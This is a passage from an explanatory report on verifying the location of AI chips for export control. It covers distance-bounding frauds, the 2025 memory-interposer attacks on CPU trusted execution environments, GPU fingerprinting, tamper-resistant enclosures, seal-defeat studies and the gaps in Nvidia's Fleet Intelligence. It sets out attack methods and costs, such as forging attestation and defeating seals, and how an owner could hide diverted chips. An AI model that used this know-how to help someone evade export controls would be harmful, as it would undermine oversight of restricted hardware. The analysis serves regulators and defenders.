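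Researchers test these protocols against a standard set of frauds. *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2011) defines four of them, and *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) describes a later addition, distance hijacking. The table applies these frauds to AI chips.

| Fraud | What it would mean for an AI chip | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation: one device poses as another | A computer near the landmark signs with a stolen key | Keeping the key secret |
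| Distance fraud: a distant device, acting alone, claims to be near | An altered chip in Shanghai tries to answer before the challenge arrives | Unpredictable challenges |
| Mafia fraud: an intermediary relays messages to an honest, distant device | A host in Tokyo passes challenges to an unaltered GPU in Shanghai | Timing the GPU's own answers |
| Terrorist fraud: a distant, dishonest device helps an accomplice but gives away nothing useful for later attempts | The Shanghai GPU gives a host in Tokyo the secret bits for one exchange | Hardware that never releases those bits |
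| Distance hijacking: a distant device exploits the timed answers of an honest one nearby | A permitted GPU in Tokyo gives the timed answers, and the Shanghai GPU signs the record | Tying each timed answer to one chip's identity |

Mafia fraud is closest to ordinary smuggling, in which the owner is dishonest but the chip works as designed. Timing is a good defense against it, since a relay can only make the chip look farther away. Distance hijacking could work for a company with many permitted chips near a landmark and a few diverted ones elsewhere. Impersonation doesn't need the distant chip to answer at all. If the owner has the chip's key, another machine can answer with it, and even perfect timing will locate only that machine.

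### The 2025 attacks on server processors

In 2025 researchers disclosed three cheap physical attacks on Intel and AMD server CPUs that have trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas meant to keep programs and data secret even from whoever runs the machine. The attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. The CPU encrypts the data it stores in memory, but current server models always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Someone who can watch or redirect the memory traffic can use this repetition to recover secrets such as keys.

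In an attack called WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 to extract the attestation key of Intel's SGX, one such protected area, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. With that key, an attacker can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", the researchers said in remarks quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the hardware for another attack, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. The attack works against both Intel's and AMD's protections, SecurityWeek reported.

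*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to servers with DDR5, a newer type of memory. The attack again cost less than $1,000 and needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The researchers extracted keys from Intel machines that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it cannot change the memory encryption through an update. An older version of SGX for consumer PCs resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued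 it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

All three attacks require physical access to the server, which gives customers of a reputable cloud company some protection. This requirement doesn't help an export regulator, because the regulator's suspect owns the server.

None of the three attacks extracts a GPU's key, because they target the host's memory modules and the GPU's identity key is on the GPU die. But Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running work on unprotected hardware. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. A verifier normally checks an attestation from the CPU as well as one from the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang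 and colleagues could forge the CPU's attestation to hide that the GPU's came from elsewhere.

A borrowed GPU signature does less damage to a location check, because the signature still identifies the GPU that made it and the timing still limits how far away that GPU can be. For about $1,000, an owner could defeat a design that trusts software on the host, for example to list the installed GPUs or hold their credentials. A design that accepts only timed signatures from the GPU avoids this weakness.

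Some attacks on CPUs need no special equipment. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors with software alone. This too is a host key, but the attack shows how design flaws can leak a chip's most basic secret. A comparable flaw in a GPU would worry a regulator more than a laboratory attack would, since an owner could repeat the extraction on thousands of chips at little extra cost. Gu and colleagues found several weaknesses in how the H100 exchanges data with its host, but none that they list exposed the device identity key.

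Chuang and colleagues report that some services responded to TEE.fail by checking that a CPU is in a secure cloud facility before trusting it. This check can help a customer who trusts the cloud company, but it is circular for export control, because the regulator would be relying on the trusted hardware to establish the location.

### Could an owner extract the GPU's own key?

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing should resist and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". The basic category includes interposers on memory buses, the kind of device used in TEE.fail. But the white paper leaves the encryption of host memory to the CPU makers, so protecting that memory depends on Intel and AMD, which both exclude interposers from the attacks they promise to resist.

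Extracting the GPU's own key would probably take a laboratory, unless someone finds a software flaw. Tee and Happel say that focused ion beams, which can cut and alter circuits at microscopic scale, and laser scanning microscopes could potentially extract the keys, but they do not report that anyone has done so on a data-centre GPU. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and difficult to remove because it is on the die itself, though the article adds that a motivated actor might try anyway. Gu and colleagues leave opening the package out of their threat model because it is technically hard and likely to permanently damage the chip.

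The risk of damaging the chip matters more to a smuggler, who wants to use it, than to a data thief, who may not care whether it survives. The key from a dead chip in Tokyo doesn't help hide a different chip in Shanghai, because each chip has its own key.

The 8,000 chips that reportedly reached Russia through India were worth about $37,500 each. If extracting the key destroyed one chip in five (an illustrative assumption), the loss would add about $9,400 to the cost of each surviving chip, not counting laboratory work. A state might pay that for a few chips, or even for many. A reseller would probably look for an easier way to cheat, such as leaving the chip unplugged. Anyone who extracted a key and kept the chip working could put a cheap computer beside the landmark to answer in the chip's place until someone noticed and revoked the certificate.

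### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel try to remove the need for a secret key. GPUs of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing varies, and a program can turn these differences into a fingerprint. The manufacturer would run the program on every chip before sale and record the results. Later, a landmark would send the chip a request to run the program again, compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one, and time the reply.

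Their program sets up a race inside the GPU, which contains many processing units that work in parallel. In each of many rounds, one thread (a single line of execution) from each unit tries to read and increase a shared counter. The numbers the threads read show the order in which they reached the counter, and that order differs from chip to chip. The landmark's challenge is a number called a seed, which determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint.

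Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs, and each run took about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They matched the new fingerprint to the registered one with the smallest total difference from it, and repeated the test for every possible split.

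A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Some runs on the same GPU differed a lot, so Tee and Happel also tried taking the better match from two runs, which raised the accuracy to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

These are good results for a first test, but 24 chips are very few compared with the tens of thousands in a large data centre. The test also measured how well the method could identify which of 24 known chips had replied. A regulator would usually know which chip was supposed to reply and would need to know how often an impostor could pass for it. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on more chips or established that fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and changes in temperature, all of which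 a chip goes through after it leaves the factory.

Registration could also become a burden, because each seed is good for only one check. Registering a seed takes eight runs, or about 23 seconds. Registering enough seeds for daily checks over five years would take nearly 12 hours per chip before sale, while weekly checks would need less than two hours.

The running time is a bigger problem. If it varies by 1%, that is 29 ms, which corresponds to 2,900 km:

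1% of 2.9 s = 0.029 s = 29 ms

29 ms × 100 km per ms = 2,900 km

Tee and Happel recognise that an owner could hide extra travel time in this variation, or gain time by optimising the program or running the GPU above its normal speed. They do not report how much the running time varied in their tests. To keep the uncertainty below 100 km, a regulator would need to know the running time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03%.

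In the Osaka example, a reply from Shanghai over the public internet takes about 48.5 ms, which is 38.5 ms over the limit. The owner could make up the difference without dark fibre by running the fingerprint program 1.3% faster.

Shortening the program from 2.9 seconds to 29 ms would cut the distance error from a 1% variation in running time to 29 km. However, Tee and Happel repeat the race over many rounds to get a clearer fingerprint from noisy measurements, so a shorter program might identify chips less reliably. The regulator could instead run the long program without timing it and use the chip's key for the timed exchange. But if the owner had stolen the key, a computer near the landmark could give the timed reply while the distant chip supplied the fingerprint.

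The method also assumes that nobody can predict a chip's fingerprint without running the program on that chip. Tee and Happel say that testing this assumption would take repeated attempts to break the method, ideally with inside knowledge of how the GPUs work. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had broken the known ones might still face a new one. But the manufacturer would have to run each program on the chips before they left its control, so a program invented later would have no trusted fingerprints for chips already sold.

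Happel works at TamperSec, a tamper-protection company with a commercial interest in the idea that chips need better protection against physical attack. This is a reason to want independent evidence of how easily someone could extract a GPU's key. It gives no particular reason to doubt the accuracy figures, and Tee and Happel have published their code and data.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* builds a fingerprint from how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load. It also told two GPUs apart perfectly, but they were different models, so the test did not show that the method can distinguish two H200s.

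The paper argues that adding the fingerprint to the network timings prevents a nearby proxy from answering for a distant GPU. In the most precise location test, however, the landmarks timed connections to an open port on the server, which does not require the GPU to answer. The certificate stores these timings alongside the fingerprint, but nothing in it proves that the GPU and the server were in the same place. The method was designed for a customer who rents a GPU and runs the measuring program. In export control, the suspect would run the program and could submit an old fingerprint unless each test used a new challenge.

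## Can hardware be built so that tampering fails or shows?

Hardware can make a chip's key hard to extract and can destroy the key when someone breaks in. It can't stop an owner from moving the chip, because a sealed server can be loaded onto a lorry without breaking the seal. For location verification, physical protection mainly serves to stop the owner from leaving behind a machine in Tokyo that can reply in place of a chip moved to Shanghai. If the protection works, the diverted chip either replies late from its new location or stops replying.

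*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, gives a detailed plan for protecting AI chips. The design, FlexHEG, puts one or more AI chips in a secure enclosure with a small extra processor that monitors the chips' work and signs statements about it. FlexHEG is meant to prove much more than location, including how much computation a training run used, but a location check would need many of the same protections.

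### Firmware that the owner cannot replace

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a chip's components. A chip with secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware at start-up and refuses to run anything unsigned. Without this check, an owner could install altered firmware that reads out the key. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an old version that the manufacturer signed before discovering a flaw in it. The chip keeps a minimum version number in protected memory and rejects anything older.

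Rollback protection is useful for location checks even though a landmark can refuse replies from outdated firmware. If the old version has a flaw that exposes the device identity key, the owner could go back to that version, copy the key and use it to certify a machine that appears to run the new firmware. Rollback protection prevents this as long as the chip received the update before the owner exploited the flaw.

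Secure boot is weaker against someone with physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb the chip's supply voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that an unprotected chip accepts unsigned firmware. Designers can make these attacks harder by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results.

### Keys that stay on the die

Keeping the key on the die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) forces most attackers to use laboratory tools. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key, so that no copy exists elsewhere. The manufacturer then needs to record only the public half, which can check signatures but not make them.

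Laboratory attacks may not stay expensive. Electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and chip factories need similar methods to find faults in their products. But features are shrinking and chips have more metal layers, so the key is harder to find. O'Gara and colleagues also see an advantage in the short working life of AI chips, which they put at about three years. If each new generation fixes the known weaknesses, attackers have to start again. Replacing chips this often helps export control less if buyers who cannot get the newest chips keep using old ones.

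### Enclosures that erase or supply the key

An enclosure is meant to keep tools away from the chip. In one design, a thin conductor zigzags through the walls and a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance. A drill or blade changes the reading. Another design sends radio waves through the enclosure and measures how they reflect, although Petrie and Aarne note that tests of the prototype have used only metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and rapid temperature changes.

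When a sensor detects a break-in, the enclosure erases the chip's key. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), proposes keeping this alarm system separate from the processor that monitors the chip, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Because a chip may still compute without its key, FlexHEG includes an option to disable the chip as well. Charged capacitors added to existing boards could send a damaging voltage through it. Engineers could also build in antifuses, tiny links that close permanently under high voltage, but this would require a new chip design. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a reactive material that burns hot enough to destroy it.

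False alarms are expensive if they disable chips. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by mistake each year (an illustrative rate), a data centre with 100,000 separately enclosed chips would lose about two chips a week. At $37,500 per chip, the average value in the reported shipments to Russia, that would cost $3.75 million a year. This is only 0.1% of what the chips cost, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts could also interfere with training runs that use thousands of chips at once.

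The sensors need power even when the server is off, including during shipping. A battery can supply it, but the designer has to decide what the enclosure does when the battery runs out. If it erases the key, a long delay in a warehouse could ruin a legitimate shipment. If it does nothing, an attacker can wait for the battery to run out and then open the enclosure without triggering the sensors.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this problem by deriving a key from random manufacturing differences in the enclosure itself:

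1. The manufacturer closes the enclosure, and a circuit inside measures the electrical properties of the mesh in its walls.
2. The circuit turns these measurements into a key, encrypts the chip's secrets with it and deletes the key.
3. At each start-up, the circuit measures the mesh again and recreates the key.
4. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements no longer give the right key and the secrets stay encrypted.

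The enclosure doesn't need a battery, because an attacker who cuts it open while the power is off destroys the information needed to recover the secrets. But recreating the key can take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks that require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that once the chip is running, the same circuit should monitor the mesh and delete the decrypted secrets if it detects a break-in.

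Petrie and Aarne doubt that a PUF alone could stop a sophisticated attacker from using a chip after opening it. The enclosure would have to encrypt something the chip needs in order to run, such as its firmware, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy that works on every chip. This objection matters less for location checks because each chip has its own attestation key, and if the chip generated that key itself, the manufacturer has no copy to leak.

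Petrie and Aarne do not include a motion sensor in their list of enclosure sensors. With a battery, one could record that someone had taken a server out of its rack, even if the server was off. But it would also react to deliveries, repairs and earthquakes, so erasing the key after every large movement would penalise many honest owners. It would be more sensible for the chip to report the movement in its next signed reply, so that the regulator could ask what happened.

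### Four levels of physical protection

Buyers of other security hardware already have a scale for comparing physical protection. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, devices that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign. It has four levels, and their physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection | What happens if someone opens the device |
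|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Nothing in particular |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or pick-resistant locks | The device shows marks of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure with sensors on its covers and doors | Opening a cover or door erases the keys |
| 4 | Sensors all round, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Breaking in from any direction should erase the keys |

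Level 2 is tamper-evident in the terms used earlier, while Levels 3 and 4 are also tamper-responding.

Few products reach Level 4, the top level. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They could not estimate what an attack would cost per device, the figure a regulator would most like to know. An attack that costs $1 million to develop and $100 to repeat is a much bigger threat to a fleet of chips than one that costs $50,000 every time.

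It is also unclear how well such protection would work on AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending standards like Levels 3 and 4 with requirements that cover high-performance hardware and side channels, which are leaks of secret information through, for example, power use or timing.

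### The record of tamper-evident seals

Seals are much simpler than sensor meshes, and inspectors could put them on servers already in use, but they have done poorly in tests. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory used quick, low-tech methods to defeat all 79 seals it examined. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston 2006) reports that the team had by then studied 244 seals in detail and defeated every one. They ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest.

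Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without the inspector noticing. Just breaking it doesn't count. Johnston gives these figures for the fastest attack on each seal, by one well-practised person working alone:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
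| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More expensive seals were barely harder to defeat, with each additional dollar adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed. Johnston also reports that none of the seals, including those used in nuclear applications, required a high-tech attack.

The evidence that inspectors would have missed the tampering is weaker than these figures suggest. Of the 393 attacks the team developed, only 7% fooled users or inspectors in blind or double-blind tests, and another 7% did so in informal ones. For 52%, the users accepted after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. The team judged the remaining 34% from its own experience because it had no user to test them on. The results are also 20 years old. Even so, a regulator would be unwise to assume that a seal will resist a practised attacker for more than a few minutes.

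Johnston thought that 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, usually a change in how people install or inspect the seal. But Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) that users almost never make such changes. The Los Alamos team's training material, on Security Laboratories' *Tamper Indicating Seals* page, describes defeating seals as mostly a matter of fooling people. Johnston wants inspectors to handle samples of attacked seals and practise spotting the most likely tricks.

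Petrie and Aarne concede that attackers can beat some older seals, but they think it would be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. A single badly closed seal could expose the whole operation, which is a greater problem for the attacker than the work itself. At 43 seconds per server, one person could defeat the seals on 10,000 servers in about 120 hours, for around $900 in supplies after buying the tools. Petrie and Aarne would add cameras, which data centres usually have already, but the regulator would need to control the footage because the owner of the cameras is also the suspect.

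### How nuclear inspectors use seals anyway

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on seals despite this record. In 2021 it verified 27,900 seals on nuclear material, important equipment at nuclear sites and its own instruments. More than 17,000 were passive seals, which have no power supply, according to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*. An inspector can close a container with a passive seal and return years later to see whether anyone has opened it.

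The best-known type of seal is a metal cap. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) reports that the IAEA had used these caps for over 50 years by 2021. Each cap has a number and a unique marking, which inspectors record before they attach it. According to the IAEA, inspectors replace the cap at the next inspection and take the old one to headquarters, where staff check that it is genuine and intact. An attacker therefore has to fool the staff at headquarters as well as the visiting inspector.

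The IAEA often adds a second seal called COBRA, which contains a cable of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable makes a unique pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they install the seal and compare it with a new image at the next visit, according to the agency. The agency has also adopted a newer passive seal with unique etched patterns that inspectors can check on site, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

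These precautions don't make the seals unbeatable. Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, later at Argonne National Laboratory, has demonstrated attacks on fibre-optic seals too. But a country that tampers with a seal risks being caught by a laboratory check, a second seal or a camera. Most countries under inspection want to look compliant, so that risk can deter them more than it would deter a shell company set up for one sale.

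A seal also reveals tampering only when someone inspects it, and the inspector has to know what is behind it. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. Seals on the real servers could have stayed intact throughout the journey.

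Johnston's proposed improvement also suggests a way to inspect remotely. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide the sign or fit a counterfeit. Johnston's "anti-evidence" seals store a secret and erase it when they detect tampering. The attacker then has no mark to hide, and the inspector checks whether the secret is still there. An enclosure that erases a chip's key works the same way. Each time a landmark requests a signature, it also checks that the key still exists, so nobody has to visit the data centre. But a missing signature could equally mean that the server is unplugged.

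### Repairs, spare parts and cooling

Technicians need to open servers, which makes them harder to seal than a cask of nuclear waste. The more chips an enclosure contains, the sooner one of them will need attention. If 5% of chips needed hands-on repair each year (again an illustrative rate), the chance of at least one repair would be:

8 chips: 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

72 chips: 1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 98%

Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs, so at this rate an inspector would have to reseal almost every such rack at least once a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare chips inside the enclosure so the system can keep working after a few chips fail. They expect this to be easier in the NVL72, whose chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Giving each chip its own enclosure would reduce the need to open enclosures, but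 engineers would have to fit each one closely to a particular chip.

The IAEA faces a similar staffing problem. A Sandia paper, *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, considers a Swedish repository for spent nuclear fuel that would need seals applied and removed almost daily for decades. The IAEA currently lets the operator apply a seal or remove it, but not both. If a regulator adopted the same rule for servers, the owner's technicians could break a seal to make a repair, but an independent auditor would have to apply the new one. A large data centre might need an auditor on site most days.

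A dishonest owner could also abuse the supply of spare parts by reporting a working chip as broken, installing a replacement and selling the original. The regulator would therefore want the replaced chip back, or at least proof that it was destroyed. O'Gara and colleagues also mention component pairing, in which each part works only with parts it has been paired with. This would make it harder to take servers apart and reuse the chips, but someone trusted would have to authorise every legitimate replacement.

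The enclosure also has to let out the chip's heat, which for Nvidia's B200 can reach 1,200 watts. If the protective layer sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that the outside coolant never enters. Technicians could then work on the outer plumbing without breaking the seal, but they would still have to open the enclosure to fix a leak inside it.

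### Which protections can existing chips get?

Proposals differ on whether chips already sold can support location verification. A table in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists adding geolocation through a firmware upgrade as a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with clear limits and a clear test of success. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect location verification to require new chips or an extra processor beside existing ones, probably with better protection against tampering.

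Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different adversaries. Scher and Thiergart want a system that could withstand a well-resourced state. Against an ordinary company, the H100's existing ability to sign a random number may be enough, and firmware could make it answer landmarks regularly. But firmware can't add a sensor mesh or antifuses, or move a badly protected key to a safer place on the die.

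Firmware also has to be signed by the manufacturer and installed by the owner. A chip that has already reached a smuggler doesn't need a landmark's approval to keep working. Operating licences, which RAND researchers proposed in 2024 and CNAS has also proposed, could change this. O'Gara and colleagues propose that the chip meter its own use, so that each licence covers a set amount of computation. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each licence also specifies a minimum firmware version, so an owner who skips updates eventually can't use the chip. However, a chip sold without a licence requirement will keep running unless its owner installs firmware that adds one.

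Published estimates give a rough idea of how long the hardware changes would take:

| Change | Possible on chips already sold? | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Yes | 1–3 years (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Extra FlexHEG processor with an enclosure | Yes | Under 2 years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart); 2–4 years to deploy if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) |
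| Protection built into the chip or its circuit board | No | 1–4 years to add to all leading designs (Petrie and Aarne) |

New designs would take longer to have an effect, because older chips would still be in use. Petrie and Aarne allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop being useful in the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. That may be too short for export control, because a company that cannot legally buy new chips has good reason to keep running old ones.

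The estimates are also less independent than they look, because the reports share authors. Onni Aarne co-wrote the FlexHEG report, the IAPS proposal for location verification and the CNAS report. James Petrie worked on both FlexHEG and the survey by O'Gara and colleagues. Gabriel Kulp, the lead author of the RAND proposal, also co-wrote that survey. They know the subject well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. Petrie and Aarne call their own estimate for new chip designs rough, because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules.

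Tests on real AI hardware would be more informative. The FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use, so it does not show whether an enclosure would survive an attack. They propose 2 to 10 person-years of work to adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to data centres, after which outside specialists would try to defeat the result. The specialists would also need to test the repair procedure, because a dishonest owner could disguise tampering as a routine repair.

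## What do current products and bills require, and would they catch tampering?

Engineers are still designing sealed enclosures for AI chips, but Nvidia already offers software that reports on its GPUs from inside customers' data centres. In November 2026 the company announced that some customers outside the United States would have to use it. By early December Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some check against diversion. The software, as Nvidia documents it, does not require a chip to sign a challenge while a landmark server times the reply, and neither does the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March.

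### From optional software to a requirement

PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had developed a location feature for its AI chips. According to TRT World, Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately but not released it. Customers would be able to install it as an optional update. It used the GPU's confidential-computing functions and estimated the chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers, which would act much like landmarks. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, and was exploring ways to support older chips.

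In its own announcement that month, Nvidia described an opt-in service that would help customers monitor power use, temperature and errors across all their GPUs, and did not mention smuggling. The service became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, and it is free.

By November Nvidia was using the software for export control. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. The stated purpose, which Martin quotes, was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion".

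Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a modest number for a company that runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalties.

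The requirement also leaves out many buyers, so a smuggler can avoid the software by buying as a business other than a neocloud. The 8,000 chips that reportedly reached Russia went through a pharmaceutical company in India, which would not count as a neocloud. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found restricted chips moving to China through research initiatives and shell companies.

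### What the GPU signs and what the owner types in

Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a program the customer installs on each server. The agent collects readings from the GPUs and the server and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent also has each GPU sign measurements of its firmware, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. In May Nvidia said this integrity check worked only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100 but does not use that chip's ability to sign.

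A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware produced the signature, but it doesn't show where the GPU is, so a chip in Shanghai would pass as easily as one in Singapore.

The location on the dashboard comes from a label called a "compute zone". Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a zone as a group of machines in a similar place, such as a data centre, state or country, and the customer assigns each machine to a group. Version 1.4 makes the zones "agent-managed", according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, but the agent only passes on the label. The customer still chooses it when enrolling the server, and may change it or leave it blank, according to the agent's manual, Nvidia's *Usage*.

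| Information | Where it comes from | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and configuration | The GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Power, temperature, use and errors | The agent on the owner's server | Nvidia describes no signature |
| Compute zone | The owner | Nvidia describes no signature |
| Time last seen | Nvidia's service, when the agent checks in | Not applicable |

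Press accounts differ on what the GPU signs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, citing The Register, reports that it signs all the readings, including network delays. Nvidia's own description, which is more reliable, mentions signatures only for the integrity measurements. Even a signed delay would be weak evidence if the owner's server measured it, because the GPU would only be signing a number the server supplied.

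Nvidia's manuals and release notes for Fleet Intelligence don't describe a timing check. Version 1.5 added measurements of network delay, but for troubleshooting. Nvidia may be running the timing check that Reuters reported and not documenting it publicly, which would make some sense for a security measure. Nvidia may also record internet addresses, since its terms for confidential computing allow it to collect them along with the GPU's identity, but a relay can disguise them.

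Nvidia may be close to having a proper check. The agent stores the address of an Nvidia service that supplies a nonce (a number used once), presumably so that each signature is new. If Nvidia sent the nonce from a server near the chip and timed the signed reply, it would have most of what a landmark check needs, though it would still have to allow for the time the agent and the GPU take to respond.

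Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature lets an auditor confirm that the report came from Nvidia and hasn't been altered since. But if the owner entered a false zone, the report will give a false location and the signature will still be valid. This matters because, according to Infobae, Nvidia says customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

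### What happens when the reports stop

If an agent stops reporting, the dashboard shows when it last reported to Nvidia's service, and the customer may get an alert. The GPU keeps working. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot switch off the GPU through the software.

Customers can stop the reports at any time. The agent's manual includes a command that removes a server from the service. It suggests using the command when decommissioning a machine or troubleshooting, and mentions no penalty. The agent can also run without sending anything to Nvidia. Nvidia's *Architecture* lists remote reporting as optional, and an offline mode saves the readings to local files for sites without internet access. These features are sensible for a maintenance tool, but for a regulator they mean that a server can stop reporting for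 many innocent reasons.

The customer also controls much of the record. It can mute alerts, delete machines from the inventory and set how long the service keeps its data (365 days by default). A regulator would want a copy that the customer cannot edit, but the release notes do not make clear whether Nvidia keeps one.

Nvidia could learn more from missing reports by comparing the GPUs that report with the GPUs it has shipped. If a company bought 1,000 and only 900 ever reported, Nvidia could ask about the other 100. The comparison would be easy for direct sales but harder for chips sold through several resellers, because Nvidia may not know who ended up with them.

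### Which owners would it catch?

Fleet Intelligence should work well for companies that want to follow the rules, a setting CNAS classifies as minimally adversarial. If an employee steals a server, the server stops reporting. If the thief sells it to another enrolled company, the same GPU identity could appear in that company's account. The software would also show a compliance department that someone has moved chips without permission, if staff keep the labels up to date.

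A covert adversary is harder to catch. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company with 1,000 enrolled servers sends 200 of them to Shanghai and wants to keep buying from Nvidia. It could leave the agent running on the moved servers and their zone set to "Malaysia". Their GPUs would still pass the daily integrity check, because they are genuine and unmodified. As long as the software uses the location the owner declares, the company would have no reason to pay for dark fibre, a memory interposer or a laboratory that can extract keys.

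The company would still risk being caught, because Nvidia might notice an odd internet address or long delays, or send someone to count the servers. Losing partner status would hurt a company that plans to keep buying, so the condition in Southeast Asia probably has some deterrent effect. The size of that effect depends on how often Nvidia looks beyond the label, which Nvidia hasn't disclosed.

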